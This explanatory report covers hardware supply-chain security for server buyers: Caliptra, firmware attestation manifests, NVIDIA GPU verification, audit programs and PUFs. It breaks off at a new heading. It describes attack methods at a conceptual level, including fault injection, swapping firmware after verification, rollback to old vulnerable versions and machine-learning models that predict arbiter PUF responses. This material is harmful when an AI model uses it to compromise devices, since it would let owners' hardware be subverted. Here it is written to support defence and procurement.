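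Chip makers can copy Caliptra's circuit design and firmware into their own chips for free. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), reports that the complete circuit has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. Anyone can contribute, but the four founders decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and control the Caliptra trademark, according to *Caliptra*, a slide presentation (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

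### What Caliptra does when a chip starts

Caliptra starts at the same time as the chip's own read-only code and derives its keys by the DICE method.

| Key | What it depends on | Who certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The UDS | The chip maker |
| LDevID | The UDS and the owner's random numbers | The IDevID key |
| First firmware key | The secret behind the LDevID, the first firmware and the chip's security state | The LDevID key |
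| Runtime key | The previous secret and the main firmware | The first firmware key |

The security state includes whether debugging is on, since debug access can expose data that the chip normally hides. Turning debugging on changes the firmware keys, and the certificate carries a debug flag.

In *passive mode*, the original design, Caliptra mostly keeps and signs records. The chip's own code loads Caliptra's firmware, which Caliptra checks before running. The chip's code also hashes each of its other firmware stages and stores the hash in Caliptra before starting that stage. Caliptra can hold up to eight of these hashes before its main firmware starts. If the chip needs to store more than eight before then, it must disable attestation until the next full restart, because the record would be incomplete.

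Like a TPM, Caliptra relies on other code to supply accurate hashes. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, an audit by the security firm NCC Group, that measurement in this arrangement actually starts with the code that loads Caliptra's firmware.

Version 2.0, which the roadmap dated to April 2025, introduced *subsystem mode*, in which Caliptra controls which firmware may run. A component such as the BMC sends firmware into the chip piece by piece. Caliptra checks and starts its own firmware, then does the same for the manufacturer control unit (MCU), a small processor that runs the chip maker's security code. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware, and Caliptra authorizes each piece. However, the MCU's read-only startup code runs before these checks, so the verifier must still trust that the chip maker wrote it correctly.

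Version 2.0 also added signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the hardware design for version 2.1 that October. Version 2.1 added quantum-resistant key exchange and a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting drives. Microsoft developed that system with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

### Which chips contain it

Few makers publicly name products that contain Caliptra. Axiado, which makes control chips for servers, has built Caliptra into its AX2000 and AX3000 chips. Bryankel reports broad adoption since version 1.0 but doesn't name any chips.

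A company's role in founding Caliptra does not reliably indicate which root of trust its chips contain. According to the market analysis firm ABI Research, NVIDIA has its own proprietary root of trust for each family of silicon in its GPUs and wants to keep both that and Caliptra available as options. ABI treats Marvell and Nuvoton only as implied adopters. A buyer of 8,000 GPUs should therefore ask which root of trust the exact model contains and, if it is Caliptra, which version and mode. *Caliptra™ Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, from Keysight, which sells such audits, states that a maker must complete a trademark audit before claiming to use Caliptra, so the buyer can also ask for evidence of that audit.

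### What reviewers have found in the code

Microsoft commissioned the NCC Group audit before the first full release. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the version 0.9 firmware. They reported 26 findings, including one discovered during retesting, and rated two as high risk. One of these would have let malicious code elsewhere in the chip interfere with the hashing circuit, so that Caliptra checked a clean firmware image and then ran a malicious one. The other would have let a new branch in Caliptra's tree of identities change an existing branch's signing key. The developers fixed 25 of the findings and accepted the risk of the remaining one, which was minor.

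The audit by Kisliakov and colleagues did not cover the hardware design, apart from a brief look at some of its cryptography. They praised the use of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but the firmware contained hundreds of passages that switch off Rust's protections, too many to review in the time available. They also found incomplete defenses against *fault injection*, in which an attacker with physical access disturbs the chip's power or clock at a precise moment to make it skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature.

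A flaw similar to the one in the hashing circuit appeared three years later. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw, which affects versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's read-only code in subsystem mode. An attacker who already controlled the MCU could modify firmware after Caliptra checked it but before Caliptra loaded it. Attestation would still report the hash of the clean version, so a verifier would have no sign that anything was wrong. The project rated the flaw medium severity because it is difficult to exploit.

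In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search Caliptra and two other open roots of trust for security flaws. The agents had a summary of each project's security rules and used the project's own test software to try to reproduce every plausible flaw. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. Of these, 46 were in Caliptra's firmware, though some may be repeats because the researchers counted findings from several runs without removing duplicates. The total also includes missing defenses that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access.

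Caliptra probably has more flaws that haven't been found. When the researchers scanned its main firmware five times with the same AI model, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan. In another test, their system found at most 17 of 34 security-relevant bugs that the project had fixed since its March 2026 release. Developers can correct changeable firmware with an update, but a flaw in the read-only code or the circuit stays in every chip already made.

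### What the specification leaves to the chip maker

The Caliptra project intends chipmakers to use its code unmodified, but they must still make many decisions themselves to produce a working chip. The specification does not cover fitting the design to a foundry's manufacturing process, physical defenses in the layout, or testing and initialization after manufacture. Chipmakers are also responsible for factory security, including protecting the UDS while equipment loads it into the chip. The threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package.

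When makers build the circuit, CHIPS Alliance's *Integration Spec* also lets them select the source of random numbers, turn on subsystem mode and substitute their own clock-control circuit. Two chips with the same version of Caliptra can therefore differ in ways that affect security.

The largest gap is that a chip could send Caliptra manipulated measurements. The specification's threat table lists this attack but leaves the mitigation blank.

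### Does an open design help the buyer?

Unlike Caliptra, OpenTitan is a complete security chip, separate from the processor it protects. MacDonald and colleagues report that it ships in Chromebooks. Its read-only code checks the next boot stage against the chip creator's keys, and that stage checks the owner's firmware. A separate chip is easier to add to an existing board than a block inside a processor, but its connections to other parts are more exposed.

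*SYNFI* (2022), a paper on testing OpenTitan's resistance to fault injection, presents an open chip as a way to avoid trusting the manufacturer. Openness does make a design easier to check. In 2021, engineers at the server maker Oxide found, by chance, an undocumented block of hardware in a closed chip that let ordinary programs alter supposedly trusted code. They believed it would have been found much earlier if the chip's read-only code had been public. The record of Caliptra, an open design, supports this view, since outsiders have found serious flaws in it and the developers have fixed many of them. Anyone can also read the fixes, whereas a customer of a closed design usually has to accept the maker's summary.

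But attackers can read the same code, as the *SYNFI* paper acknowledges, and AI has made it cheap to search for flaws. Most of MacDonald and colleagues' scans cost less than $200. Cheap searches favor defenders before manufacture, when they can still change the design. After manufacture, a newly discovered flaw in the circuit helps attackers more, because the owner cannot repair it. If many makers adopt the same block, one such flaw could affect processors, network cards and drives from different companies.

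The claim that users don't have to trust the manufacturer fails for a more basic reason. The project publishes a description of the circuit's logic, which the chip maker combines with a much larger private design. Software then turns the result into a physical layout, and a foundry manufactures it. Someone at any of these stages could add a circuit that leaks the UDS. The altered chip would produce the same certificates and measurements as an unaltered one, because measurements cover code and configuration but not the arrangement of the transistors.

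To find the extra circuit, a laboratory would have to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the images with the maker's layout, which the Caliptra project does not publish. This process destroys the chip. A buyer with 8,000 GPUs could destroy a few for testing, but a clean result would not rule out a few altered chips among the rest. For most buyers, an open root of trust reduces the risk of design mistakes, but they still have to rely on the maker, the foundry and anyone who inspects them to prevent deliberate tampering.

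## Who decides what good firmware looks like?

A measurement is a hash, and the hash of altered firmware looks as random as the hash of the genuine version. To tell them apart, a verifier needs a reference value from someone who knows which code belongs there. The project team received the expected hashes for the three Seagate drives in NIST's laboratory directly, before the test.

Three drives need few reference values, but the order of 1,000 servers includes processors, GPUs, network cards and BMCs from several companies, each releasing firmware on its own schedule. Staff who collected the values by email would soon fall behind, and an attacker who slipped one false value into their list could make altered firmware pass. Some makers therefore publish their values in a signed file called a *reference integrity manifest* (RIM).

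### What a manifest contains

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024) divides a RIM into a base manifest and optional support manifests. The base manifest names its creator, the product and version it covers, and the manufacturer and model of the computer. It also has a unique identifier, a list of hashes and the creator's signature. For a simple device, those hashes are the reference values. One example lists two firmware files, each with a name, version, size and SHA-256 hash.

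For a more complex machine, the base manifest contains the hashes of the support manifests, which hold the reference values for firmware, startup events and settings. One signature on the base manifest then protects all the files, because changing a support manifest changes its hash. An OEM can also include a drive maker's manifest inside its own without invalidating the drive maker's signature.

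An integrator who updates firmware before delivery must sign a supplementary manifest that refers to the earlier one. Each patch from the manufacturer also needs a new manifest. The verifier collects all the manifests and follows the references between them, much as it applies delta certificates to a parts list.

The Trusted Computing Group's document defines the fields but leaves the exact file format to other specifications. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a file format, CoRIM, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

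| | RIM information model | CoRIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it defines | The fields a manifest needs | The file format and a model procedure for the verifier |
| Encoding | XML, a text format, or CBOR, a compact binary format | CBOR |
| Where the reference values are | In the base manifest or its support manifests | In entries called tags, with one type for hardware and firmware and another for software |
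| How a maker corrects or updates values | A new manifest linked to the old one | A new tag that replaces or supplements the old one, or a new list of active tags |

In both formats, the creator signs the manifest and other parties may add signatures. CoRIM also permits an unsigned manifest if it is sent over a secure connection, in which case the verifier relies on the sender's identity.

In CoRIM's model procedure, the verifier tracks who made each claim. If a GPU reports a hash that also appears in its maker's manifest, the verifier records that the maker backs that hash. The verifier's owner sets a policy on whose claims to accept about which components. A buyer would normally accept a network card maker's signature for the card's firmware but not for the BMC's. The buyer, or whoever runs the verifier for the buyer, therefore makes the final decision about what counts as good firmware.

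CoRIM is not yet a standard. Draft 12, dated November 1, 2026, is in working group last call, the last round of comments within the group responsible for it, and still needs approval from the wider IETF. In *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*, Fioccola (2026) raised minor concerns about draft 09 to resolve before publication. Companies already use the format. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes manifests that follow draft 06 and warns that they may change when the specification is final. Anyone writing verification software now should check which draft each manifest follows.

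### Checking an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's GPU attestation shows how a verifier uses manifests in practice. It supports the company's confidential computing feature, which aims to protect a customer's data from whoever operates the server. Much of the system is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting calls to NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools on an H100 GPU.

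The verifier first collects five certificates.

| Certificate | Where it comes from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | Contains the public key for checking the GPU's report |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies this particular GPU |
| Provisioner | The driver | Belongs to the authority that signed the device identity certificate |
| Model | The driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
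| Root | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Serves as the trust anchor |

The driver runs on the server under examination, so an attacker who controlled it could supply a false root certificate and a chain to match. The verifier prevents this by using its own copy of the root. It checks the signatures in the chain and queries an NVIDIA online service for revoked certificates. The verifier therefore needs a connection to NVIDIA, which complicates NIST's advice to keep a new computer on an isolated network until it passes.

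Next, the GPU signs an attestation report with a key that depends on both its built-in secret and its firmware, much as in DICE. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or its configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware in the GPU's flash memory), which the verifier uses to fetch a manifest for each. After checking each manifest's signature and certificate chain, the verifier compiles a list of permitted values from the manifests and compares the 64 records with it.

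Suppose 63 records match and record 23 does not. With the fields that NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes, the verdict would include these results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the report contain the verifier's nonce? | True |
| Did the verifier obtain the driver manifest? | True |
| Did the verifier obtain the VBIOS manifest? | True |
| Do the measurements match the manifests? | Fail |

A single wrong record makes the verifier report that the GPU is not in the expected state. The buyer still has to find out why, since an attacker may have altered the firmware or the maker may have left a legitimate value out of the manifest. CoRIM gives each tag a version number partly so that a maker can add a missing value later.

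The driver manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The reply adds that NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver's kernel module, which runs inside the operating system. A user in the thread reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified version of that module. To detect an altered driver, a buyer has to measure the server's own software through the processor's attestation.

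NVIDIA creates the manifests while building its drivers and VBIOS, according to its *Introduction* to the manifest service. It also designs the GPU, writes the firmware and issues the certificates. Customers can also have NVIDIA's remote service check the report. Intel describes an arrangement with two independent verifiers, in which Intel's service checks the processor and NVIDIA's checks the GPU using NVIDIA's reference values. A buyer who runs the verifier in-house doesn't need NVIDIA to produce the result, but still relies on it for every value in the comparison.

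### Missing manifests, old versions and local settings

Sometimes the verifier can't find a manifest. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* explains that the confidential computing feature may not support the installed driver or VBIOS version. If the problem persists on a supported version, the guide tells users to stop using the machine and report the failure to NVIDIA and the machine's owner. A buyer should treat a missing manifest as a failed check, not a warning. Otherwise, altered firmware could avoid the comparison by reporting a version that doesn't exist.

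The number of manifests grows quickly. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows that driver manifests vary by product and driver version, while VBIOS manifests vary by board. An example on an IETF wiki also appears to include the VBIOS version in the manifest's name. A fleet with one GPU product, four board variants, three VBIOS versions for each and five driver versions would therefore need 17 manifests:

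4 × 3 + 5 = 17

The same service covers network cards and switches, which add their own manifests. During an update, the verifier has to accept both the old and the new values until the last server has changed over. If an administrator installs the firmware before adding its manifest, healthy servers start to fail attestation.

Settings cause a different problem because they can vary between servers with identical code. The Trusted Computing Group notes that adding a firmware password or changing the boot order, the sequence in which a server looks for an operating system, may change the server's measurements. One measurement of NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card is a hash of the OEM's platform firmware configuration, so the same card could give different values in servers from two OEMs. NVIDIA's documentation shows which measurements its network device manifests include. If a measurement isn't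 included, the buyer has to get a value from the OEM or leave the measurement unchecked. Leaving it unchecked could let an attacker weaken a security setting without changing the code.

Old firmware is harder to deal with because a manifest's signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the version it describes. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues traced, the GPU's report identifies the firmware version and the verifier fetches the manifest for it. An attacker could therefore install an old, vulnerable version that NVIDIA released, and every record would match as long as that version's manifest remained available and valid.

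Buyers can set a minimum version, since NVIDIA's verdict includes the driver and VBIOS version numbers. With CoRIM, a maker can specify the lowest acceptable security version number, and a manifest can also have an expiry date. None of these measures stops old firmware from running. That requires rollback protection, which makes the device refuse versions older than a set minimum.

### Who is in a position to vouch?

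Several parties could supply reference values or some other assurance about firmware, and each sees a different part of a server's history.

| Who vouches | What they can know | What they cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Component maker | Which code it built and released | Which version and settings the OEM chose |
| OEM | What it installed in this model of server | What happened to the server after it left the factory |
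| Cloud operator | Which firmware it approved and what its other servers report | Whether all those servers arrived with the same hidden change |
| Independent reviewer | Whether the code it examined has flaws that it can recognize | Which code a particular server is running |
| Buyer who records a baseline | What the server reported on arrival | Whether somebody had already altered it |

Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues recommend that the party who knows most about a component supply its values. For a GPU or network card, that is usually the maker. For a server's main firmware, it is usually the OEM, because many OEMs modify firmware they license from a specialist developer, and the developer's hash would not match the modified version.

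Makers and OEMs can say exactly which code they released, but a reference value doesn't indicate the quality of that code. If an insider adds a back door before the final build, the manifest will contain the hash of the altered version, and every affected server will pass attestation.

A large cloud operator can compare thousands of servers and test firmware before approving it. These checks are useful when the operator is the buyer, but its approval is less useful to a customer who rents the servers and wants protection from the operator. Under the security model for NVIDIA's confidential computing, whoever controls the host may be hostile and may install different firmware on the GPU. A customer who accepts the operator's reference values gives up much of the protection from the operator.

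### Independent review through S.A.F.E.

An outside reviewer can help judge whether the official code is any good, which the maker's manifest does not show. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., sets up a shared process so that each large customer does not have to commission its own audit. A device maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list and gives it the source code and design documents. The reviewer looks for flaws, the maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests the fixes.

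A technical committee approves the reviewers, based largely on sample reports. New reviewers get a one-year trial and may then receive approval for one to three years at a time. A company that the device maker controls cannot review that maker's products, and neither can a firm with ties to sellers of software exploits. The maker still selects the reviewer and helps set the scope of the review.

The program has three levels of review. The first covers code and architecture, the second adds the boundaries between components that should not fully trust each other, and the third adds physical attacks. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the reviewer NCC Group, describes a third-level review in which the team used fault injection against a device's main chip and quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass its firmware checks.

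The public sees only a short report, signed by the reviewer. It identifies the device and the exact firmware by its hash, describes the scope of the review and lists each remaining vulnerability with a severity score. The maker receives a longer report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The maker also decides whether to publish the short report and may withhold unfixed vulnerabilities, typically for up to 90 days. The review of Caliptra was unusually open because NCC Group published the full report.

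S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, so a published report does not mean that a product passed. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page still calls a reviewed device an "approved product", which a buyer could easily misread. A companion document, S.O.L.I.D., released in January 2026, sets security requirements for different types of device. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, these include rollback protection and firmware measurements that a verifier can request over SPDM. If a product misses a requirement, the reviewer explains whether it is still secure.

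The framework gives no count of products with published reports, but a Microsoft requirement may increase the number. Microsoft announced that, from October 2025, companies that want it to sign certain startup software would need an annual audit by an approved reviewer. According to ivision, a firm that sells S.A.F.E. reviews, S.A.F.E. is the required audit.

Reports are in a public repository, sorted by vendor, year and product, so the buyer of 1,000 servers can search for each component. The buyer needs a report that matches the firmware version as well as the model. S.A.F.E. requires a review of every production version, with follow-up reviews focusing on changes. However, a maker that releases firmware often may ship a version before its report appears. If the device measures the same file that the reviewer hashed, the buyer can compare the two hashes to confirm that a server is running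 the reviewed code.

### Recording a baseline on arrival

For a component with no manifest, a buyer can record its measurements on delivery and use them as reference values. This *baseline* requires no help from the maker and captures the server's actual settings. An IT department can also put the values in a supplementary manifest and sign it. The baseline will reveal most later changes to the measured code, such as a technician installing altered firmware during a repair.

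But if somebody altered the firmware before delivery, the baseline treats the altered version as correct. Suppose a carrier's employee installs malicious BMC firmware and the buyer then records its hash. The server will pass every later check. If an administrator reinstalls the official firmware, the hash will change and the monitoring software will report the clean version as a fault.

Buyers can reduce this risk by using the makers' manifests wherever they exist and taking a baseline only for the remaining measurements. They can also compare identical servers before accepting any values. If 997 BMCs report one hash and three report another, someone should examine those three. The comparison finds nothing if an attacker altered all 1,000 in the same way. A buyer could catch that by comparing them with another server of the same model bought through a different reseller and carrier, but that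 server would have the same altered firmware if the tampering happened at the factory.

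## Can a physical fingerprint or an added security chip prove a part is genuine?

Somebody in the factory might copy a secret while equipment burns it into a chip's fuses. To avoid this, engineers have proposed the *physically unclonable function* (PUF), which derives the secret from random manufacturing differences, so the factory has no secret to load. Firmware manifests don't help with a part that runs no firmware. If such a part has no other means of proving its identity, engineers have proposed that the maker add a separate authenticator, which is a small security chip.

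### Memory cells and racing signals

An SRAM PUF uses static random-access memory, the fast memory inside most processors. Each cell holds one bit in two matched halves that work against each other. When the power comes on, before any program has written to the cell, the slightly stronger half determines whether the cell settles at 0 or 1. No two transistors are exactly alike, so each cell tends toward one value and usually repeats it. Reading 256 cells at power-up gives a 256-bit response. The chip needs little extra circuitry because the memory is already there.

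In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a chain of stages. An input called a *challenge* has one bit for each stage, which determines whether the signals go straight through or swap paths. At the end, a circuit called the arbiter outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. A chain of 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, about 18 quintillion, and each gives a one-bit response. A verifier that needs 256 bits sends 256 challenges.

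Researchers call the arbiter type a *strong PUF* and the SRAM type a *weak PUF*. The names refer to the number of challenges each type accepts and are a poor guide to security.

### Enrolling a chip and checking it later

The maker enrolls each chip by measuring its response many times, ideally at several temperatures and voltages, and discarding the bits that keep changing. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026), a survey of the field, scores each bit's stability as |2*p* − 1|, where *p* is the share of readings that give a 1. A bit that reads 1 in 19 of 20 measurements scores 0.9, while one that reads 1 half the time scores 0.

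For an arbiter PUF, the maker stores a list of challenges and responses. A verifier later sends some of those challenges and compares the new responses with the stored ones. The verifier should use each challenge only once, since an eavesdropper could replay an old response. An SRAM PUF has only one response, so the chip normally keeps that response internal and derives a key from it.

Two readings of the same chip rarely match exactly, so the verifier counts the bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. The *intra-device distance* is the share of bits that differ between repeated readings of one chip, and should be close to zero. The *inter-device distance* is the share that differ between two chips given the same challenges, and is ideally 50%, because unrelated random bits agree half the time. The verifier accepts a chip if the distance between its response and the enrolled one is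 below a threshold set between these two values.

Suppose the response has 256 bits, each bit has a 5% chance of differing from its enrolled value, and responses from different chips differ in 50% of their bits. A genuine chip will then differ from its record in about 13 bits and a wrong chip in about 128. If the verifier accepts up to 64 differing bits, it wrongly rejects a genuine chip with probability

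Σ C(256, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95²⁵⁶⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 65 to 256, ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻²⁷

and wrongly accepts another chip with probability

Σ C(256, *i*) ÷ 2²⁵⁶, for *i* from 0 to 64, ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶

where C(256, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of 256. An order with 8,000 GPUs contains about 32 million pairs, and the chance that any pair would be confused is about eight in a billion.

Both calculations assume that every bit varies independently, which may not be true of real chips. If neighboring cells always varied together in groups of eight, the 256 bits would carry only as much information as 32. The chance of accepting a wrong chip would then rise to about 1 in 290, and the chance of rejecting a genuine one to about 1 in 52,000. Even with independent bits, about 2% of genuine chips would fail if heat or aging raised the noise from 5% to 20%. None of these figures applies to an attacker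 who can work out the right responses.

### Turning a noisy response into a key

A threshold is enough for recognizing a chip but not for cryptography, because a key with one wrong bit is useless. The chip therefore needs an error-correcting code. During enrollment, it produces a key and some *helper data*, and stores the helper data. At each later start, it combines the new response with the helper data to recover the same key.

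The simplest code repeats each key bit. Suppose five cells read 10110 at enrollment and the key bit is 1, which the code encodes as 11111. The chip compares the two strings position by position, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and stores the result, 01001, as helper data. At the next start the third cell flips, so the cells read 10010. The chip compares this with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011, and a majority vote recovers the 1.

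With five cells per key bit, the majority vote is still correct if two cells flip. At 5% noise, each vote goes wrong about once in 860 attempts, but a 128-bit key needs all 128 votes to be right, so it would fail at about 14% of starts. Using nine cells per bit cuts this to about 0.4% and raises the number of cells from 640 to 1,152. Practical designs use more efficient codes, but they still need more cells to be more reliable.

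The helper data reveals which cells agree with one another but not whether they read 0 or 1, so it can be public if the cells have no overall bias. If most cells start at 1, the helper data leaks some information about the key. Karimian also warns that an attacker who can modify the helper data may learn about the key from how the decoding behaves.

The chip can then derive its signing keys from the recovered secret, just as it would from a secret stored in fuses. The factory must still have the chip's public key certified, and an attacker could substitute another key at that point even if the chip uses a PUF.

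### Predicting an arbiter PUF

An arbiter PUF has an enormous number of challenges but very few hidden numbers. Writing each challenge bit *c* as +1 or −1, engineers model a 64-stage chain as

response = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₄*x*₆₄)

Each *x*ᵢ is the product of the challenge bits from stage *i* to the end, so anyone who sees the challenge can calculate it. Each *w*ᵢ is a fixed difference in delay at one stage. An attacker who estimates the 64 delay differences can predict the response to every challenge, and estimating such weights from examples is a routine machine learning task.

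Researchers first carried out a successful modeling attack in 2005. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) measured how many challenge-response pairs an attacker needs and extended the attack to more complex designs. *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (Wisiol, Mühl and colleagues, 2020) and *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) then attacked designs that had resisted earlier attempts.

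| Design, with 64 stages unless noted | Training pairs | Accuracy | Tested on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 640 | 95% | Simulation | Rührmair and colleagues |
| One chain | 18,050 | 99.9% | Simulation | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Six chains combined | 200,000 | 99% | Simulation | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Interpose PUF, eight chains in each layer | Up to 300 million | Over 95% | Simulation | Wisiol and colleagues |
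| Nine chains combined (stages not given here) | 75,000 | Over 96% for each chain | Programmable chip | *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* |

The attack on a single chain took a hundredth of a second with 640 pairs and reached 95% accuracy. A real arbiter PUF repeats its own responses about that consistently when the temperature changes by 45°C, so a verifier lenient enough to accept the real chip would probably accept the imitation too. Longer chains barely help. Rührmair and colleagues estimated that an attacker needs about 0.5 × (*k* + 1) ÷ *ε* pairs, where *k* is the number of stages and *ε* the error rate, so doubling the stages only about doubles the number of pairs needed.

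Designers responded by combining several chains with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if an odd number of chains do. The attack on six combined chains took 31 hours. But XOR also increases the noise, because an error in one chain flips the result. If each chain gives the wrong bit 5% of the time, a combination of six does so about 23% of the time, which limits how many chains designers can add.

The Interpose PUF, published in 2019, feeds the output of one group of chains into the middle of another group's challenge. It resisted the attacks known at the time, but Wisiol and colleagues broke it a year later by modeling the two groups separately. The hardest cases took up to 750 million challenge-response pairs and weeks of computing, though a chip that produces a million responses per second would generate that many pairs in under 13 minutes.

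The 2023 attack shows that real hardware is vulnerable as well, but its accuracy figure applies to each of the nine chains separately. If the chains' errors were independent, the prediction for the combined output would be right only about 75% of the time. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs*, published in 2022, had already used neural networks to model both simulated and physical PUFs, with about a tenth as many pairs as earlier attacks needed.

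Another defense is to limit how many challenge-response pairs an attacker can collect. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) describes a "lockdown" protocol that closes the open interface, and reports that no attack at that time could break more than nine combined chains with the 100 million pairs available. A chip can also hash its responses before releasing them, which defeats modeling unless the attacker can probe the signals inside. But the chip must correct errors in the responses before hashing them, so the arbiter PUF loses much of its appeal as a simple, cheap circuit.

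New designs continue to appear. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) tested one against several standard learning methods and found that decision trees memorized the training pairs but predicted new ones poorly. This is weak evidence of resistance, since the Interpose PUF also resisted attacks until somebody designed one specifically for it. In *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid depending on particular attacks by calculating how much the known responses reveal about the rest, without training a model. They found that even one known response gives some information about others in the Configurable Tristate PUF, which nobody had publicly broken. Their calculation measures the information available to an attacker, but not the effort needed to exploit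 it.

After two decades of modeling attacks, a buyer has little reason to rely on an arbiter PUF that answers challenges from anyone. SRAM PUFs escape these attacks because they have no unseen responses to predict, but an attacker with the right laboratory equipment might read the cells' output inside the chip. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) notes that many silicon PUFs remain vulnerable to physical cloning, despite being named "unclonable".

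### Adding a security chip to the board

A maker can instead solder a *secure element*, a small chip with a protected private key and a certificate, onto a network card or power supply. The server sends the element a nonce, and the element returns a signature, much as the Seagate drives did in NIST's laboratory. The maker doesn't have to redesign the part's main chip.

The price of the element is a minor obstacle. AFCEA, a US defense technology association, quotes a starting price of 25 cents for existing security devices. At that price, adding one to each of the order's 32,000 memory modules would cost $8,000, a tiny fraction of the price of 1,000 AI servers. The module maker would also have to find room on the board, connect the element, load or certify its key and persuade server makers to check it.

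For cheaper parts, even 25 cents may be too much. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2014), asked for proposals for a security chip, or "dielet," that would cost less than a penny and measure 100 by 100 micrometers, about the width of a human hair. Each dielet would contain an encryption engine and tamper sensors, and fit inside the packaging of an ordinary chip. The program, Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD), aimed to make counterfeiting too expensive to be worthwhile. Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015) lists contracts of $12.3 million for Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million for SRI International and $4.1 million for Draper Laboratory.

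A dielet has no battery or wires, so an inspector holds a radio probe close to the chip to power the dielet and send it a cryptographic challenge. An online server checks the reply. DARPA set a target of up to 100,000 transistors running on less than 50 microwatts. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”* describes a version that Northrop Grumman's team designed to be only 20 micrometers thick. A poster published by DARPA shows that SRI put a dielet inside the package of a programmable chip and authenticated it.

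Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) still described the dielets as prototypes. AFCEA later reported that SHIELD was in its final stages and would be followed by a new program on building security into chip designs. SHIELD therefore seems to have shown that the technology works, but not to have produced a standard part that server buyers can ask for. The probe's short range would also be awkward for these buyers, since someone would have to open every server and reach each chip. The method fits better at a board maker's receiving desk, where the chips are still loose.

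### Chiplets inside one package

Some processors and GPUs consist of several *chiplets*, separate pieces of silicon that share a package. Like a server buyer, a company that buys chiplets from different suppliers may receive a copy or a used part. The chiplets often sit on a silicon base that carries signals between them. Packaging engineers call this base an interposer, but unlike the spying device of the same name, it is a normal part of the product.

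*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes using the base as the fingerprint. The design needs a base with reconfigurable wiring, which is still mostly a research technology. Signals race along pairs of routes across the base, and the results form a 256-bit value. Enrollment ties each chiplet's identity to this value. Later, the base and the chiplet run a joint calculation that yields only "accept" or "reject", so neither has to reveal its secret.

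The base can also test its own wiring. It sends signals along two similar routes and speeds up the slower route in small steps until its signal arrives first. Most pairs should need about the same number of steps, so a pair that needs many more may contain a hidden circuit. Unlike most of the methods so far, this test looks for a physical change and not just a wrong identity.

In simulation, InterPUF reproduced 98% of its bits, and its output differed by about 46% between devices. Machine-learning attacks reached 47% accuracy, no better than guessing, but the history of arbiter PUFs gives reason to doubt that figure. Nobody has reported building InterPUF. Tashdid and colleagues assume that enrollment is honest, and they do not check what is inside a chiplet. They criticize two earlier schemes, SAFE-SiP for depending on a central hub and GATE-SiP for using a test port where an attacker could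 intercept messages. But their own design puts the controller in the base, so everyone has to trust the base's manufacturer.

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CITADEL, a system that works inside a single chip. It scatters PUF cells among the chip's circuit blocks and combines their readings into one identity. An online database records that identity and the chip's lifecycle stage. If a foundry secretly makes extra chips, their identities will be missing from the database. If a recycler sells a used chip as new, the database can show that it has already been in service, which a fingerprint alone cannot do.

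### The binding problem

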